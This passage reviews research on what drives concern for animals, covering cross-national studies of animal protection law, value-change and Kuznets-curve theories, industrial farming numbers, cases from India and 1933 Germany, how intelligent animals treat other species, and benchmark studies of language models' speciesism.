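In *Determinants of Animal Protection Policy*, Holst and Martens compared the 2014 grades of 48 countries with income per person, democracy, general civic activism and the number of animal protection organisations per 10,000 square kilometres. Richer countries seemed to have better grades, but neither income nor civic activism made a significant difference once the researchers adjusted for the other factors.

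More democratic countries and those with more animal protection organisations did tend to get higher grades. Each extra point on a democracy scale from −10 to 10 multiplied the odds of a higher grade by 1.44, and doubling the number of organisations multiplied them by 1.91. In the model, a fully autocratic country with an average number of organisations had an 89% chance of getting one of the two lowest grades.

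The result for income is ambiguous in the same way as the adjustment for qualifications in the 1970 cohort. Income had a correlation of 0.72 with the density of organisations and 0.53 with democracy. If wealth gives people the time and money to found organisations, and those organisations win new laws, then adjusting for organisations hides part of wealth's effect on the laws. Holst and Martens also warn that a sample of 48 countries could miss a real effect of income. They divided the number of organisations by land area, which makes crowded countries such as the Netherlands look especially active.

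Hung (2026), in *Animal Welfare and Policy Risk Index (AWPRI)*, compared the 2020 grades of 24 countries with 12 national statistics. The best predictor of a country's grade for farm animals was the rule of law, meaning how far the law constrains those in power (correlation 0.78, or 0.63 after adjusting for income). Countries with better grades for farm animals also slaughtered more animals per person (0.49) and got more of their protein from animals (0.55). Hung attributes this to wealth, since richer countries tend both to eat more animal protein and to pass more welfare laws. However, countries that scored higher on a broader measure of animal use, which included seafood and total meat supply, tended to get worse grades.

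*Animals in world society* (Zapp, Frank and Marques, 2022) studied when 195 countries changed their laws on animals. By 2020, 53 countries mentioned animals in their constitutions, and 42 had ordinary laws recognising animals as beings with feelings, dignity or worth of their own. Poland's 1997 law, for example, declares that an animal is a living creature capable of suffering and "is not a thing".

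When Zapp and colleagues considered only conditions inside each country, a country ten times as rich as another adopted a law of this kind at about 2.6 times the rate. This effect disappeared when they also accounted for international influences, such as the human rights treaties a country had ratified and its ties to international animal charities. Zapp and colleagues argue that governments copy legal models that circulate internationally, and that the idea of rights spreads from humans to animals. Richer countries were slower than poorer ones to mention animals in their constitutions.

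Singer would welcome a link between human rights and animal protection, and Zapp and colleagues cite his idea of an expanding circle in support of it. But their estimate of the link's size is not believable, since it implies that each additional human rights treaty makes a country more than 250 times as likely to adopt an animal protection law in a given year. A government can also copy another country's law without accepting the argument for it.

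None of these studies included average years of schooling. The closest measure was the number of veterinary schools per person. Zapp and colleagues found that countries with more of these schools per person tended to recognize animals as beings earlier, but this association no longer held once they accounted for the international influences. Even with better data, it would be hard to separate the effect of schooling from the effects of wealth and democracy by comparing 50 countries.

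### Whether public opinion follows the same pattern

In *Exploring Public Support for Farmed Animal Welfare Policy and Advocacy*, Bryant, Hopwood and colleagues (2024) asked 20,802 people in 23 countries how strongly they agreed that companies and governments should make sure farm animals are treated well. People in countries with weaker farm animal laws gave slightly less support, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and national income. As Faunalytics' *Global Attitudes Towards Animal Welfare* points out, public opinion may have produced the laws, or the laws may have influenced opinion.

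A country's wealth seems to have little to do with how widely its people extend moral concern. Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2023), in *Moral expansiveness around the world*, measured this in 6,665 people at 41 universities, using a questionnaire Crimston had helped to develop. The average score was 46 out of 90. Differences between countries accounted for only about 4% of the variation in scores. National income, general prosperity and democracy had no detectable relation to the scores.

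Nearly all the participants were students, so the study can't show whether education matters. Students in poor countries may also be unusually well off. The score adds together concern for relatives, strangers, villains, animals and plants, so two countries could have the same average even if their people differ greatly in their concern for animals.

### Inglehart's theory of value change

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart suggested how wealth might eventually change what people care about. For most of history, few people could be sure of surviving (Inglehart, 2007). After the Second World War, economic growth and the welfare state allowed a generation in rich countries to grow up taking survival for granted. Inglehart argued that this generation gave less priority to order and economic security, and more to postmaterialist values such as self-expression and quality of life.

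His theory is that people give priority to whatever is scarce, so those who have always had enough to eat worry about other things, and that people mostly keep the priorities they formed when young. Values therefore change slowly, as secure generations replace insecure ones, and a country may become rich decades before its politics reflects that wealth.

Inglehart seems not to have applied the theory to animals, but Franklin, Tranter and White argue in *Explaining Support for Animal Rights* that it should apply to them. Postmaterialists tend to support environmental causes and equal standing for excluded groups. A farmer who has known hunger may feel less able to worry about how his pigs live than his granddaughter, who has never missed a meal.

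Franklin and colleagues tested this with a 1993 survey of people in the United States, West Germany, Japan, Australia, Bulgaria and the Philippines. Respondents said whether animals should have the same moral rights as humans, and whether it is right to use animals in medical tests if doing so might save human lives. If the theory applied, young, well-educated and postmaterialist people should have been the most sympathetic to animals, especially in the four richer countries.

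The results gave the theory little support. Postmaterialist values were hardly related to support for animals' moral rights in the United States or Australia. In West Germany they had a significant effect, but age and sex mattered more. The oldest people were the most supportive in West Germany, Japan and Australia. In all four richer countries, people who had been to university or college tended to be less supportive. These values predicted opinions about medical testing better, though only in Bulgaria, Japan and West Germany. In every country, values, age, education and sex together accounted for less than 8% of the variation in answers to either question.

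The results are evidence against the idea that education and security generally make people support animals' interests. But the survey is old, and giving animals "the same moral rights" as humans is an extreme proposal. Someone who wants to ban cages might reject it, and educated people may be more likely to notice how much it implies.

Franklin and colleagues prefer an explanation that is nearly the opposite of Inglehart's. They suggest that as jobs, neighbourhoods and families become less stable, people turn to pets for lasting companionship and come to see animals as beings that matter. This would explain why support was so widespread, because loneliness and instability affect people of every age and class. However, Franklin and colleagues did not test the idea directly.

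Inglehart's theory could still help explain animal protection laws. A small postmaterialist minority could start the organisations that Holst and Martens found to be so important, even if most other people in the country had no strong opinions about animals.

### Whether harm falls once countries become rich

In 1955 the economist Simon Kuznets suggested that inequality first rises and then falls as a country develops. Other economists later proposed the same pattern for pollution, and Frank (2008), in *Is there an "animal welfare Kuznets curve"?*, proposed it for harm to animals. People who escape poverty can afford more meat, and farms industrialise to supply it. Once people have as much meat as they want, they may spend further income on better treatment for the animals.

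The simplest curve of this kind is

*H* = *aY* − *bY*²,

where *H* is harm, *Y* is income, and *a* and *b* are positive numbers. Harm peaks when *Y* is *a*/2*b*. Suppose income is in thousands of dollars, *a* is 4 and *b* is 0.05. Harm rises from 0 to 60 as income goes from zero to $20,000, and then only to 80 at $40,000, where it peaks. By $60,000 it has fallen back to 60. A researcher with no data above $40,000 would see the curve flatten but would have to guess whether it later turned down.

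Frank examined farming, laboratories, pets and the fur trade. Some measures of harm had passed a peak, but others showed no sign of one. According to Holst and Martens, his best evidence of improvement concerned pets and came only from the United States. He found no similar fall in harm to farm animals, and suggested that people's emotional bonds with their pets might explain the difference. The difference is also close to what one would expect if intelligence serves the interests of the strong.

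Later studies have found little evidence that farm animals benefit from a country's growing wealth. Lombardini and others looked for a turning point in Finland between 1975 and 2008, a period in which income per person roughly doubled. Holst and Martens report that the number of farm animals slaughtered there each year never reached a peak.

Olsson and Alexandrie studied 155 countries from 1992 to 2013. They estimated how many years of farm animals' lives went into producing each person's meat, milk and eggs. This is a better measure than kilograms of meat, which would stay the same if people switched from beef to chicken. The number of years rose with income, but more slowly in richer countries, and they concluded that it might begin to fall above some level of income.

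Countries with strict animal protection laws do not necessarily eat less meat. In a student thesis, Wahlstedt (2025) found that income was the most consistent predictor of beef consumption and that countries with moderately strong animal protection laws ate more beef. Wealth probably explains much of this, as it does in Hung's comparison.

How evenly a country shares its wealth may also matter. Holst and Martens describe a 2013 study by Morris, in which high-income countries had banned more of the harshest farming practices if their incomes were more equal. The pattern disappeared when he scored American state laws more thoroughly. Morris also recognised that some societies may be fairer to both people and animals, without equality causing the better treatment.

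### The scale and growth of industrial farming

People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, up from about 8 billion in 1961, when the Food and Agriculture Organization's records begin. Chickens account for most of the increase, from under 7 billion to around 75 billion. Growth in the human population, from about 3 billion to 8 billion, explains only part of the rise. The number of animals killed per person also rose, from fewer than 3 a year to about 10.

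Fish are harder to count because governments record their weight rather than their number. Researchers estimate the number by dividing the total weight of each species by the typical weight of one fish. This gives an estimate of about 80 to 170 billion farmed fish killed in 2019, probably more than the number of land animals slaughtered.

About three quarters of farmed land animals, or 23 billion at any one time, are on factory farms. Far more animals are slaughtered each year because most chickens raised for meat live only a few weeks.

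Better treatment of each animal can go with greater total suffering. Let *N* be the number of animals and *s* the average suffering of each, so that total suffering is

*T* = *N* × *s*.

If reforms halved each animal's suffering while the number of animals grew eightfold, total suffering would quadruple. To keep the total from rising, the reforms would have to remove seven eighths of each animal's suffering. These figures are invented, and nobody can measure suffering this precisely. But the number of land animals slaughtered has grown about tenfold since 1961, and the move into close confinement probably made life worse for many of them.

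So even if Pinker is right that concern for animals has grown, it has probably not kept up with people's growing power to use them.

### Cage rules in 2025 and 2026

The rules on hen cages show how far the law now protects animals in a profitable industry. The European Union banned small, bare "battery" cages in 2012, but it still allows larger ones with perches and nest boxes. In 2021 the European Commission promised that by 2023 it would propose ending the use of cages. It missed that deadline and later planned to publish proposals in 2026. The British government said in December 2025 that it wanted to move away from the remaining hen cages and from farrowing crates, and in early 2026 it consulted on ending hen cages by 2032.

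In the United States, bans on selling eggs from caged hens took effect in Michigan and Colorado at the start of 2025. Bird flu then killed millions of hens and egg prices soared. In February Nevada suspended its own ban for 120 days. In July the federal government sued California, arguing that the state's rules had raised egg prices and conflicted with federal law.

Many food companies had promised to stop using eggs from caged hens by the end of 2025. McDonald's reached its American target about two years early, while the supermarket chain Kroger replaced its target of 100% cage-free eggs with one of about 70% by 2030.

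These changes give some support to two of the views. Singer can point out that governments and companies have accepted extra costs to protect hens, even though hens are profitable animals. But Nevada suspended its protection within weeks of a rise in prices, although neither the hens' capacity to suffer nor the arguments against cages had changed. That is what one would expect if people protect animals mainly when it costs them little.

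### Why concern and industrial farming have grown together

One reason is that meat became cheaper. Breeders produced faster-growing chickens, drugs controlled disease in crowded sheds, and machines replaced workers. Suppose a shopper buys a chicken whenever her enjoyment of it is worth more than its price plus her discomfort about how it lived. If the price is $8 and her discomfort is worth $1, her enjoyment must be worth more than $9. If the price falls to $4 and her discomfort doubles to $2, her enjoyment only has to be worth more than $6. She will buy more chicken even though she cares twice as much about how it lived.

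Falling prices can therefore explain much of the growth even if no one became more callous. The meat paradox still needs another explanation at the national scale, where people who say they object to factory farming keep buying its products.

Distance from farms and slaughterhouses may help people avoid this discomfort. Faunalytics reports that people in the survey by Bryant and colleagues guessed, on average, that 50% to 70% of the meat in their country came from factory farms. The actual figure was at least 75% in 86% of the countries, so the guesses there were too low. But the "actual" figures were estimates of the share of laying hens in cages. Large sheds of uncaged hens did not count as factory farms, so people in countries such as Germany, where few hens are caged, may underestimate industrial farming by more than the comparison shows.

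Ignorance probably explains less than this suggests. Diners in the canteen experiment changed what they ate after learning about intensive farming, but the change disappeared within two weeks. Veterinary students who are familiar with livestock are, if anything, less troubled by standard farm practices than other students.

Another possibility is that people want stricter rules for everyone but see little point in changing only their own purchases, as in the model of Californian egg buyers. Concern would then affect laws more than shopping, and countries where voters can propose laws directly would protect animals better. This partly fits the United States, where, according to Time (2024), many states have passed animal welfare measures by popular vote while federal protection remains minimal.

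Time blames the weakness of federal law on lobbying and campaign money from the farm industry. A rule that costs a pig company millions of dollars gives it a strong reason to hire lobbyists, while most voters who dislike sow stalls have other priorities when they choose a candidate. The importance of animal protection organisations in Holst and Martens's results fits this explanation, since such organisations turn scattered concern into political pressure. But they may also be more common where concern is already strong.

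These explanations can all be true at once. Cheaper production best explains why numbers grew so much, and political weakness helps explain why laws did so little to stop it. A country that passes a strict law may also replace its own products with imports from animals kept in worse conditions, as Britain did with pork.

### Low meat consumption in India

India is evidence against the view that concern for animals depends on wealth. Its income per person, adjusted for lower prices, is less than a fifth of that of the United States, yet about four in ten adults call themselves vegetarian. The average Indian eats less than 10 kilograms of meat a year, compared with more than 100 for the average American.

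Poverty partly explains India's low use of animals. On Hung's measure, which runs from 0 to 1, India scored 0.32 in 2022, compared with 0.76 for the United States. Nigeria (0.23) and Kenya (0.16) scored even lower than India, though neither has a widespread tradition of vegetarianism. But poverty can't be the whole explanation, because Indians are on average richer than Kenyans and eat less meat. Hung warns that Kenya's low score does not mean that animals there are well protected.

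Religion and custom probably explain much of the difference, but their influence on law is less clear. India mentioned animals in its constitution in 1949, before any other country in the study by Zapp and colleagues. The passage is mostly about farming and cattle, and the researchers class it as treating animals as natural resources. An amendment in 1976 made compassion for living creatures a duty of every citizen. Countries with more Hindus and Buddhists tended to mention animals in their constitutions earlier, but the effect became uncertain after Zapp and colleagues accounted for international influences. These countries were no quicker to recognise animals as beings in ordinary law.

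People who eat little meat can still use many animals. India produces more milk than any other country, and dairy farmers have little use for male calves. Most of its commercial egg farms keep hens in cages. A vegetarian who eats eggs every day may be responsible for more animal suffering than a neighbour who occasionally eats goat.

India shows that a large modern society can limit its use of some animals before it becomes rich. It is weaker evidence of concern for animals, because many Indians inherited their diet. Rising incomes will allow a better test, because if Indians who can afford meat still avoid it, their customs protect animals more than poverty does.

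### Nazi Germany's animal protection law

In 1933 Germany was one of the best-educated countries in the world, and its scientists had won more Nobel Prizes than those of any other country. That year the new Nazi government passed some of the strictest animal protection laws anywhere. In April it required slaughterers to stun animals before bleeding them, which in practice banned kosher slaughter. In August Hermann Göring announced a ban on vivisection in Prussia, the largest German state, and threatened to send offenders to concentration camps. In November a broader law made it a crime to torment or roughly mistreat an animal without need, with up to two years in prison. That law restricted experiments on live animals but still allowed them under licence.

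The same government later murdered about six million Jews. In 1942 it forbade Jews to keep pets, and many had to give up their dogs and cats to be killed. German doctors performed experiments on prisoners that the law would have restricted on dogs.

One explanation is that the laws were propaganda and a means of persecution. This fits the April law well, since antisemites had long used kosher slaughter to portray Jews as cruel. It fits the November law less well, since German animal protection societies had campaigned for stricter laws for decades and West Germany kept it in force until 1972. Some of the November law's supporters probably did care about animals.

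If so, moral concern sometimes reaches animals before it reaches all humans, contrary to what Lecky supposed. Kirkland and colleagues cite research in which some people gave more moral worth to animals and ecosystems than to human outsiders. The Nazis were an extreme case, since they protected dogs while denying millions of people any moral concern.

The law also fits badly with explanations based on security or democracy. The Depression had left millions of Germans out of work, and the Nazis had just abolished free elections. One country can't refute a statistical tendency, but Germany's case does show that a strict law requires neither security nor democracy. Singer could reply that his argument depends on people being free to demand reasons from one another, and that the Nazis imprisoned those who did. That might explain why reasoning did not protect the Jews, but then something other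 than free debate must explain the animal protection law.

The case also shows a limit of grading countries by their laws. The April law required stunning without a religious exemption, which World Animal Protection also requires for its highest grade for farm animals. People can support such a rule to spare animals pain or to harm a religious minority, and the wording of the law may be the same either way.

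## How chimpanzees, elephants, dolphins and whales treat other species

Evidence about people comes from a single species, whose members share the same basic emotions. Chimpanzees, elephants, dolphins and whales are also intelligent by animal standards, but their minds evolved under different conditions. There is little sign that they treat weaker species better than simpler animals do, as we would expect if intelligence alone made animals gentler. Chimpanzees, elephants and dolphins have all killed animals they did not eat, and most of their apparent kindness to other species has explanations that don't require concern.

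### How biologists compare animal intelligence

IQ scores are no use for comparing species, so biologists rely on other measures, which often disagree. Brain size is the simplest, but larger bodies usually have larger brains. The psychologist Harry Jerison therefore divided an animal's brain weight by the weight typical of a mammal its size. With both weights in grams, his encephalisation quotient is

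EQ = brain weight / (0.12 × body weight^(2/3)).

The encephalization quotient divides an animal's brain weight by the brain weight expected for a typical mammal of the same body weight, so a typical mammal scores 1. A 45-kilogram chimpanzee with a 390-gram brain scores about 2.6. A 30-tonne humpback whale has a brain of about 4.7 kilograms, compared with the expected 11.6 kilograms, so it scores only 0.4, about the same as a mouse. Critics argue that much of a whale's weight is blubber, which needs little brain to control it.

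Ranking species by neurons gives a different order again. Researchers have estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice as many as a human. The African elephant has only about 6 billion, although its brain is much heavier than ours.

Behavioural tests have their own problems. Many puzzles favour animals with hands, and humpbacks can't be tested in a laboratory. Chimpanzees, dolphins and Asian elephants have passed a test in which an animal uses a mirror to inspect a mark on its body, but so has a small reef fish, the cleaner wrasse. Most biologists would still call a chimpanzee or a dolphin more cognitively complex than a rabbit, but they would find it much harder to rank the humpback, the species with the best-documented cases of apparent help.

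### Chimpanzees that hunt monkeys and kill gorillas

At Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park, chimpanzees hunt red colobus monkeys in large groups. The monkeys often stand their ground, which might work against one attacker but fails against many. *Chimpanzees Are Over-Hunting Their Prey To Local Extinction* (Mohdin, 2015) reports that researchers saw 556 hunts between 1995 and 2014, 356 of them of red colobus. *Influence of chimpanzee predation on the red colobus population at Ngogo* (Teelen, 2008) uses birth and death rates to project the monkeys' numbers and concludes that they could not withstand hunting at that rate.

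Lwanga, Struhsaker and colleagues (2011), in *Primate population dynamics over 32.9 years at Ngogo, Kibale National Park, Uganda*, counted primates along the same route for almost 33 years and estimated that red colobus monkeys had declined by about 89%. They attributed most of the decline to hunting by chimpanzees. The chimpanzees live mainly on fruit, but they hunted more monkeys of other species as red colobus became rarer.

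Cooperation and learning probably make chimpanzees better hunters, which fits the idea that intelligence helps animals act on motives they already have. But intelligence can't explain why some chimpanzees hunt much more than others. *Hunting of mammals by central chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes)* compares a community in Loango National Park, Gabon, with several others, including two communities in Kibale, Ngogo and Kanyawara. The Loango chimpanzees hunted less often than those at Ngogo but more often than those at Kanyawara. Ngogo has the largest chimpanzee community on record, so the number of hunters may matter more than how clever each one is.

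The Loango chimpanzees also live alongside gorillas. *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas* (Southern, Deschner and Pika, 2021) reports nine peaceful meetings between the two species from 2014 to 2018. In two, the apes fed in the same trees. In 2019 the researchers saw two more meetings, and both times a party of 27 chimpanzees attacked a much smaller group of gorillas and killed an infant.

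In the first attack, about nine male chimpanzees surrounded the adult male gorilla and hit him until he retreated. One of them then hit the captured infant three times. An adolescent female took the infant and lay on her back holding it. After it died, she played with the body for about half an hour. The chimpanzees did not eat this infant, but an adult female ate most of the one they killed in the second attack.

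Southern and colleagues consider whether the chimpanzees were hunting, removing competitors for food, or treating the gorillas like a rival chimpanzee community. Both attacks happened at the edge of the chimpanzees' territory, where males patrol together and sometimes kill neighbouring chimpanzees, which fits the last explanation. Two attacks are too few to decide between the three.

### Dolphins and killer whales that kill porpoises

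Bottlenose dolphins kill harbour porpoises, their smaller relatives, without eating them. *Violent interactions between bottle-nosed dolphins and harbor porpoises* (Ross and Wilson, 1996) reports that 63% of the porpoises stranded around the Moray Firth in Scotland had died of injuries such as broken bones and damaged organs. Cuts on their skin matched the spacing of dolphins' teeth. The figure covers only porpoises that washed ashore, so it doesn't mean that dolphins cause most porpoise deaths.

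The killer whale is the largest species of dolphin. The Southern Residents, an endangered population off the west coast of North America, eat fish, mainly Chinook salmon. In *Harassment and killing of porpoises (“phocoenacide”) by fish-eating Southern Resident killer whales*, Giles, Teman and colleagues (2023) collected 78 reports of these whales harassing porpoises between 1962 and 2020. The whales chased porpoises, tossed them, held them in their mouths or balanced them above the water, for three minutes to five hours. At least 28 incidents probably ended in a porpoise's death, and the outcome of the other 50 is unknown. No observer saw a whale eat a porpoise, even though the population is short of salmon.

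The habit of harassing porpoises seems to spread by learning. The Southern Resident killer whales live in three family pods. Until 2005, one pod harassed porpoises significantly more often than the others, but after that the difference was no longer clear. Because whale watching increased over these years, Giles and colleagues adjusted for how many days researchers had seen each pod.

They suggest three explanations:

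- **Play.** Young whales had the highest rates of harassment, and some whales carried on after the porpoise was dead. But the young whales' rates were not reliably higher than those of most other age groups.
- **Hunting practice.** Where observers knew the age of a lone porpoise, it was a newborn or calf in 32 of 40 cases. Porpoises of that age are about the size of an adult Chinook salmon.
- **Misdirected parental care.** A whale may lift a porpoise to the surface as it would lift a weak calf of its own. This could apply to some females, but males took part at almost the same rate.

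None of these explanations requires the whales to want the porpoise to suffer. In terms of the earlier model of concern as *S* × *K*, observers on a boat can't tell whether a whale doesn't understand that the porpoise is drowning (a low *K*) or understands and doesn't mind (a low *S*).

Some killer whales hunt seals and porpoises for food, while others in the same waters do not. In UC Davis' *Why Are Killer Whales Harassing and Killing Porpoises Without Eating Them?*, Giles attributes this difference in diet to ecology and culture. A seal is therefore much safer near the second population, though both belong to the same species.

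### Why young elephants killed rhinoceroses

Elephants eat only plants and rarely kill rhinoceroses. But in South Africa's Hluhluwe-Umfolozi Park they killed 58 white and five black rhinos between 1991 and 2001, mostly by goring them. *Killing of black and white rhinoceroses by African elephants in Hluhluwe-Umfolozi Park* (Slotow, Balfour and Howison, 2001) reports that elephants killed up to 50 more in another park, Pilanesberg, between 1992 and 1997.

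The killers at Pilanesberg were young males, orphaned when managers shot their families to control elephant numbers in Kruger National Park. The managers then moved the orphans to Pilanesberg, and they grew up without older bulls. Male elephants periodically enter musth, a state of raised hormones and aggression. Older bulls normally suppress musth in younger ones, so it first occurs at about 28, but these orphans entered it from the age of 18.

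In early 1998, managers brought six older bull elephants to Pilanesberg. The young males' musth subsided and they stopped killing rhinos. Staff had previously shot elephants found near dead rhinos, but the killing resumed when another young male came into musth. Hluhluwe-Umfolozi received ten older bulls in May 2000. Elephants there had killed 21 rhinos in the second half of 1999, but they killed none between September 2000 and May 2001 and only two in the next five months.

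This is better evidence about cause than most observations of wild animals, because managers brought in older bulls and the killing then fell in both parks. The older bulls made the young males less dangerous to rhinos by changing their hormones and behaviour, not their intelligence.

Rhinos' response to threats may also have made them more vulnerable. According to the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, most animals quickly give way to an aggressive bull elephant, but a rhino tends to stand its ground. The attacks could also have begun as play. In Time's *Young, Single and Out of Control*, a researcher describes often seeing young elephants throw sticks at rhinos.

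### Whether humpback whales rescue other animals

Humpback whales sometimes approach killer whales that are attacking another animal and get in their way. *Humpback whales interfering when mammal-eating killer whales attack other species* (Pitman, Deecke and colleagues, 2016) compiles accounts of 115 interactions between humpbacks and killer whales from 1951 to 2012. In 56 of these, the killer whales were attacking or eating prey that observers could identify. The prey was another humpback in 11% of those cases and a different species in 89%, usually a sea lion but sometimes a seal, a gray whale or an ocean sunfish.

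In at least 31 of 56 interactions with attacking killer whales, humpback whales chased them, bellowed, or slapped and slashed with their tails and flippers. Some humpbacks travelled more than a kilometre to reach an attack, and in one case they stayed for over seven hours. During an attack on Weddell seals in Antarctica, a humpback lifted a seal onto its chest.

The humpbacks usually did not save victims of other species. Of the 44 whose fate observers recorded, 36 died, some probably before the humpbacks arrived. All seven humpback victims whose fate is known survived, but humpbacks are much harder to kill than sea lions.

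Pitman and colleagues think that humpbacks interfering in killer whale attacks are mainly mobbing, which means harassing a predator to drive it away. Killer whales that eat mammals hunt in near silence but often call once an attack has begun. A distant humpback can hear these calls but probably can't tell what the victim is. If the victim might be a related calf, the humpback could benefit from interfering whenever it hears an attack.

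A simple calculation shows when this would work. Let *q* be the chance that the victim is a humpback, *b* the benefit of interfering to a humpback victim, *r* how closely the two whales are related, and *c* the cost to the whale that interferes. Natural selection can favour going to every attack if

*q* × *r* × *b* > *c*.

If *q* is 0.11, then *r* × *b* must be about nine times *c*. That is possible, because interfering could save a calf's life, while killer whales seldom threaten a healthy adult humpback. But 0.11 is the share of victims in recorded encounters, and the share among all the attacks that humpbacks hear could differ.

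This explains why a humpback might approach, but it less easily explains why the humpback would stay after finding that the victim is a sea lion. It might still benefit from driving the killer whales out of an area where humpback calves live, or it might be too agitated to stop. The humpbacks always acted aggressively when the victim was another humpback, but they sometimes left or merely watched when it was another species. Pitman and colleagues conclude that they can't rule out altruism towards other species, even if it is unintentional.

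The observations themselves are open to dispute. In one video, humpbacks slap their tails beside a sea lion. Pitman thought they were aiming at the killer whales, but four of his co-authors thought they were trying to hit the sea lion.

Mobbing doesn't require a complex mind, since birds, fish and insects do it too. A small bird that drives off a hawk may protect other species nearby without any concern for them.

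### An adopted calf and captured monkeys

An adoption in French Polynesia is a more plausible example of concern for another species. In 2014, a wild bottlenose dolphin near the atoll of Rangiroa adopted a calf that was probably a melon-headed whale, although she already had a calf of her own. The adopted calf stayed with her for almost three years, and observers saw it nursing.

The usual explanation is misdirected parental care. A dolphin with a young calf is ready to nurse and protect, and a persistent orphan may trigger the same behaviour. However, explaining how the behaviour evolved doesn't show what the dolphin felt. Human sympathy for animals may also have grown out of care for children, yet people can value an animal for its own sake. The adoption might therefore have involved real concern, though any such concern probably depended more on maternal feeling than on intelligence.

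Bonobos, close relatives of chimpanzees, have a reputation for gentleness and kill one another far less often than chimpanzees do. Researchers at Lilungu, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, saw bonobos catch young monkeys and handle them like dolls instead of eating them. The handling was sometimes rough, and some of the monkeys died. Elsewhere, bonobos hunt and eat monkeys. A bonobo that carries a monkey around may be playing or practising parental care, and neither requires concern for the monkey.

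### Whether complex animals are gentler

These cases can't show how often complex animals help or harm others, because people are more likely to report striking events. Most of the humpback records came from chance sightings, and almost two thirds came from Monterey Bay in California or southeast Alaska, where many people watch whales. Old stories about dolphins saving swimmers are even more skewed, because any swimmers whom dolphins pushed out to sea may not have survived to report it.

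Less intelligent animals also kill other species without eating them. Giles and colleagues cite a review of land carnivores in which 27 species killed members of 54 others. Of the 21 killer species with data on eating, eight sometimes left their victims uneaten and three always did. Lions, for example, kill many cheetahs and African wild dogs.

Species that differ in intelligence often also differ in diet and social life. Chimpanzees kill more monkeys than gorillas do, but chimpanzees hunt and gorillas mostly eat plants. A fair comparison would cover many species and match close relatives with similar diets and group sizes. It would count how often each species harmed, ignored or helped animals it could easily overpower, in ordinary encounters as well as dramatic ones.

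This evidence does little to weaken Singer's view, because his argument starts with beings that can ask one another for reasons. Chimpanzees live in complex societies, but as far as anyone knows they can't ask one another to justify killing a monkey. The cases do count against the simpler idea that intelligence makes animals gentler even when they can't ask for reasons.

Complexity may instead widen the range of ways a species treats others. Animals that learn from each other can pick up new habits, as the killer whales apparently did in their treatment of porpoises. Long childhoods give them time to play, and strong parental care can occasionally extend to another species. The same Loango chimpanzees fed peacefully beside gorillas in some years and killed gorilla infants in another.

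But biologists have watched chimpanzees and killer whales for decades, often recognising individual animals, and would probably notice more variety in other species if they watched them as closely. Simple animals also treat other species in very different ways. Some ants protect aphids and feed on the sugary liquid they produce, while others raid the nests of other ant species and carry off the young to work for them. Each ant species mostly keeps to one way of life, though, whereas chimpanzees of the same species differ greatly from one forest to another.

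## Whether more capable language models show more concern for animals

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, allow a more controlled comparison than animals do. They differ greatly in ability, they don't eat meat, and researchers can put the same question to all of them. So far, ability has poorly predicted how they treat animals. More capable models do better on some tests and worse on others, and adding a line to the instructions can affect the results more than changing the model.

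Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, then train it further to give the kinds of answers they prefer. Nobody knows whether the resulting model can value anything for its own sake, so these tests measure only what models write and choose.

### Whether newer models condemn more

*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies. For the first, the researchers built SpeciesismBench, a set of 1,003 statements such as a remark praising boots made of buffalo hide. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the statements, and the researchers checked them and asked 17 models whether each one was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models labelled 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% wrong. They condemned using animals for fur most often (49%) and for meat least often (28%), much as Western societies do.

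| Developer | Share of statements labelled wrong, from older to newer models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 38%, GPT-4o 36%, o1 35%, o3-mini 23%, GPT-4.1 30% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash 47%, 2 Flash 34%, 2.5 Flash 30% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 30%, 3.7 Sonnet 19%, 4 Sonnet 21% |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B 32%, 3.3 70B 53%, 4 Maverick 43% |
| DeepSeek | V3 33%, R1 40% |
| xAI | Grok 3 39% |

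The newest OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models condemned fewer statements than the oldest ones did, while Meta's and DeepSeek's condemned more. Llama 3.1 405B condemned far fewer statements than Llama 3.3 70B, though it has nearly six times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). DeepSeek's R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, condemned more than V3, but o3-mini also reasons and condemned the fewest of the five OpenAI models.

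These figures are weak evidence that newer models are less concerned about animals. A model might call the remark about boots acceptable because the speaker is only describing a purchase. Jotautaitė and colleagues also had no human scores on SpeciesismBench, so it is unclear whether 34% is low.

### How models compare with people

The second study did include human scores from earlier research. Seven models answered the Speciesism Scale: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3. All scored below the human average of 3.64, from 1.84 for DeepSeek-R1 to 3.30 for Llama 4 Maverick. Jotautaitė and colleagues call the difference slight, though the models' average of about 2.4 is roughly one standard deviation below the human average. The scale was probably in the models' training text, and they may have learned which answers sound ethical.

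The models favoured animals less when choosing between lives. In a scenario with two sinking boats, they nearly always saved one person rather than as many as 100 dogs or pigs. On a scale where zero means no preference and about 15 means always saving the humans, they scored between 13.4 and 15 when the animals were dogs. American adults scored 9.9, and children aged five to nine scored 0.2.

In another set of dilemmas, a human and a chimpanzee had the same fatal illness and there was medicine for only one. People favoured the human even when the chimpanzee was more intelligent. None of the seven models had a preference when the two were equally intelligent, and five favoured the chimpanzee when it was more intelligent. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that models give weight to mental ability rather than to species. Singer could accept some of this, since he does not think all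 lives are equally valuable. But it is not reassuring for weaker beings, which would be denied the medicine for being less intelligent. The questions also drew attention to intelligence, so the models may have taken it as a hint about how to answer.

The third study asked four models to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating an animal. If the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, they continued approvingly or without objection 59% of the time. If it was a cat, dog or dolphin, they objected 95% of the time. They also justified violence in 19% of the answers about farmed animals, but in under 1% of the others. Gemini 1.5 Pro, however, objected to most of the phrases about farmed animals too. Part of the gap may come from training models to refuse requests that sound criminal, since killing a pet is illegal in many places and killing a chicken for dinner is not. Even so, the models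 made the same distinction between pets and farm animals that most Western societies do.

### What happens when users push back

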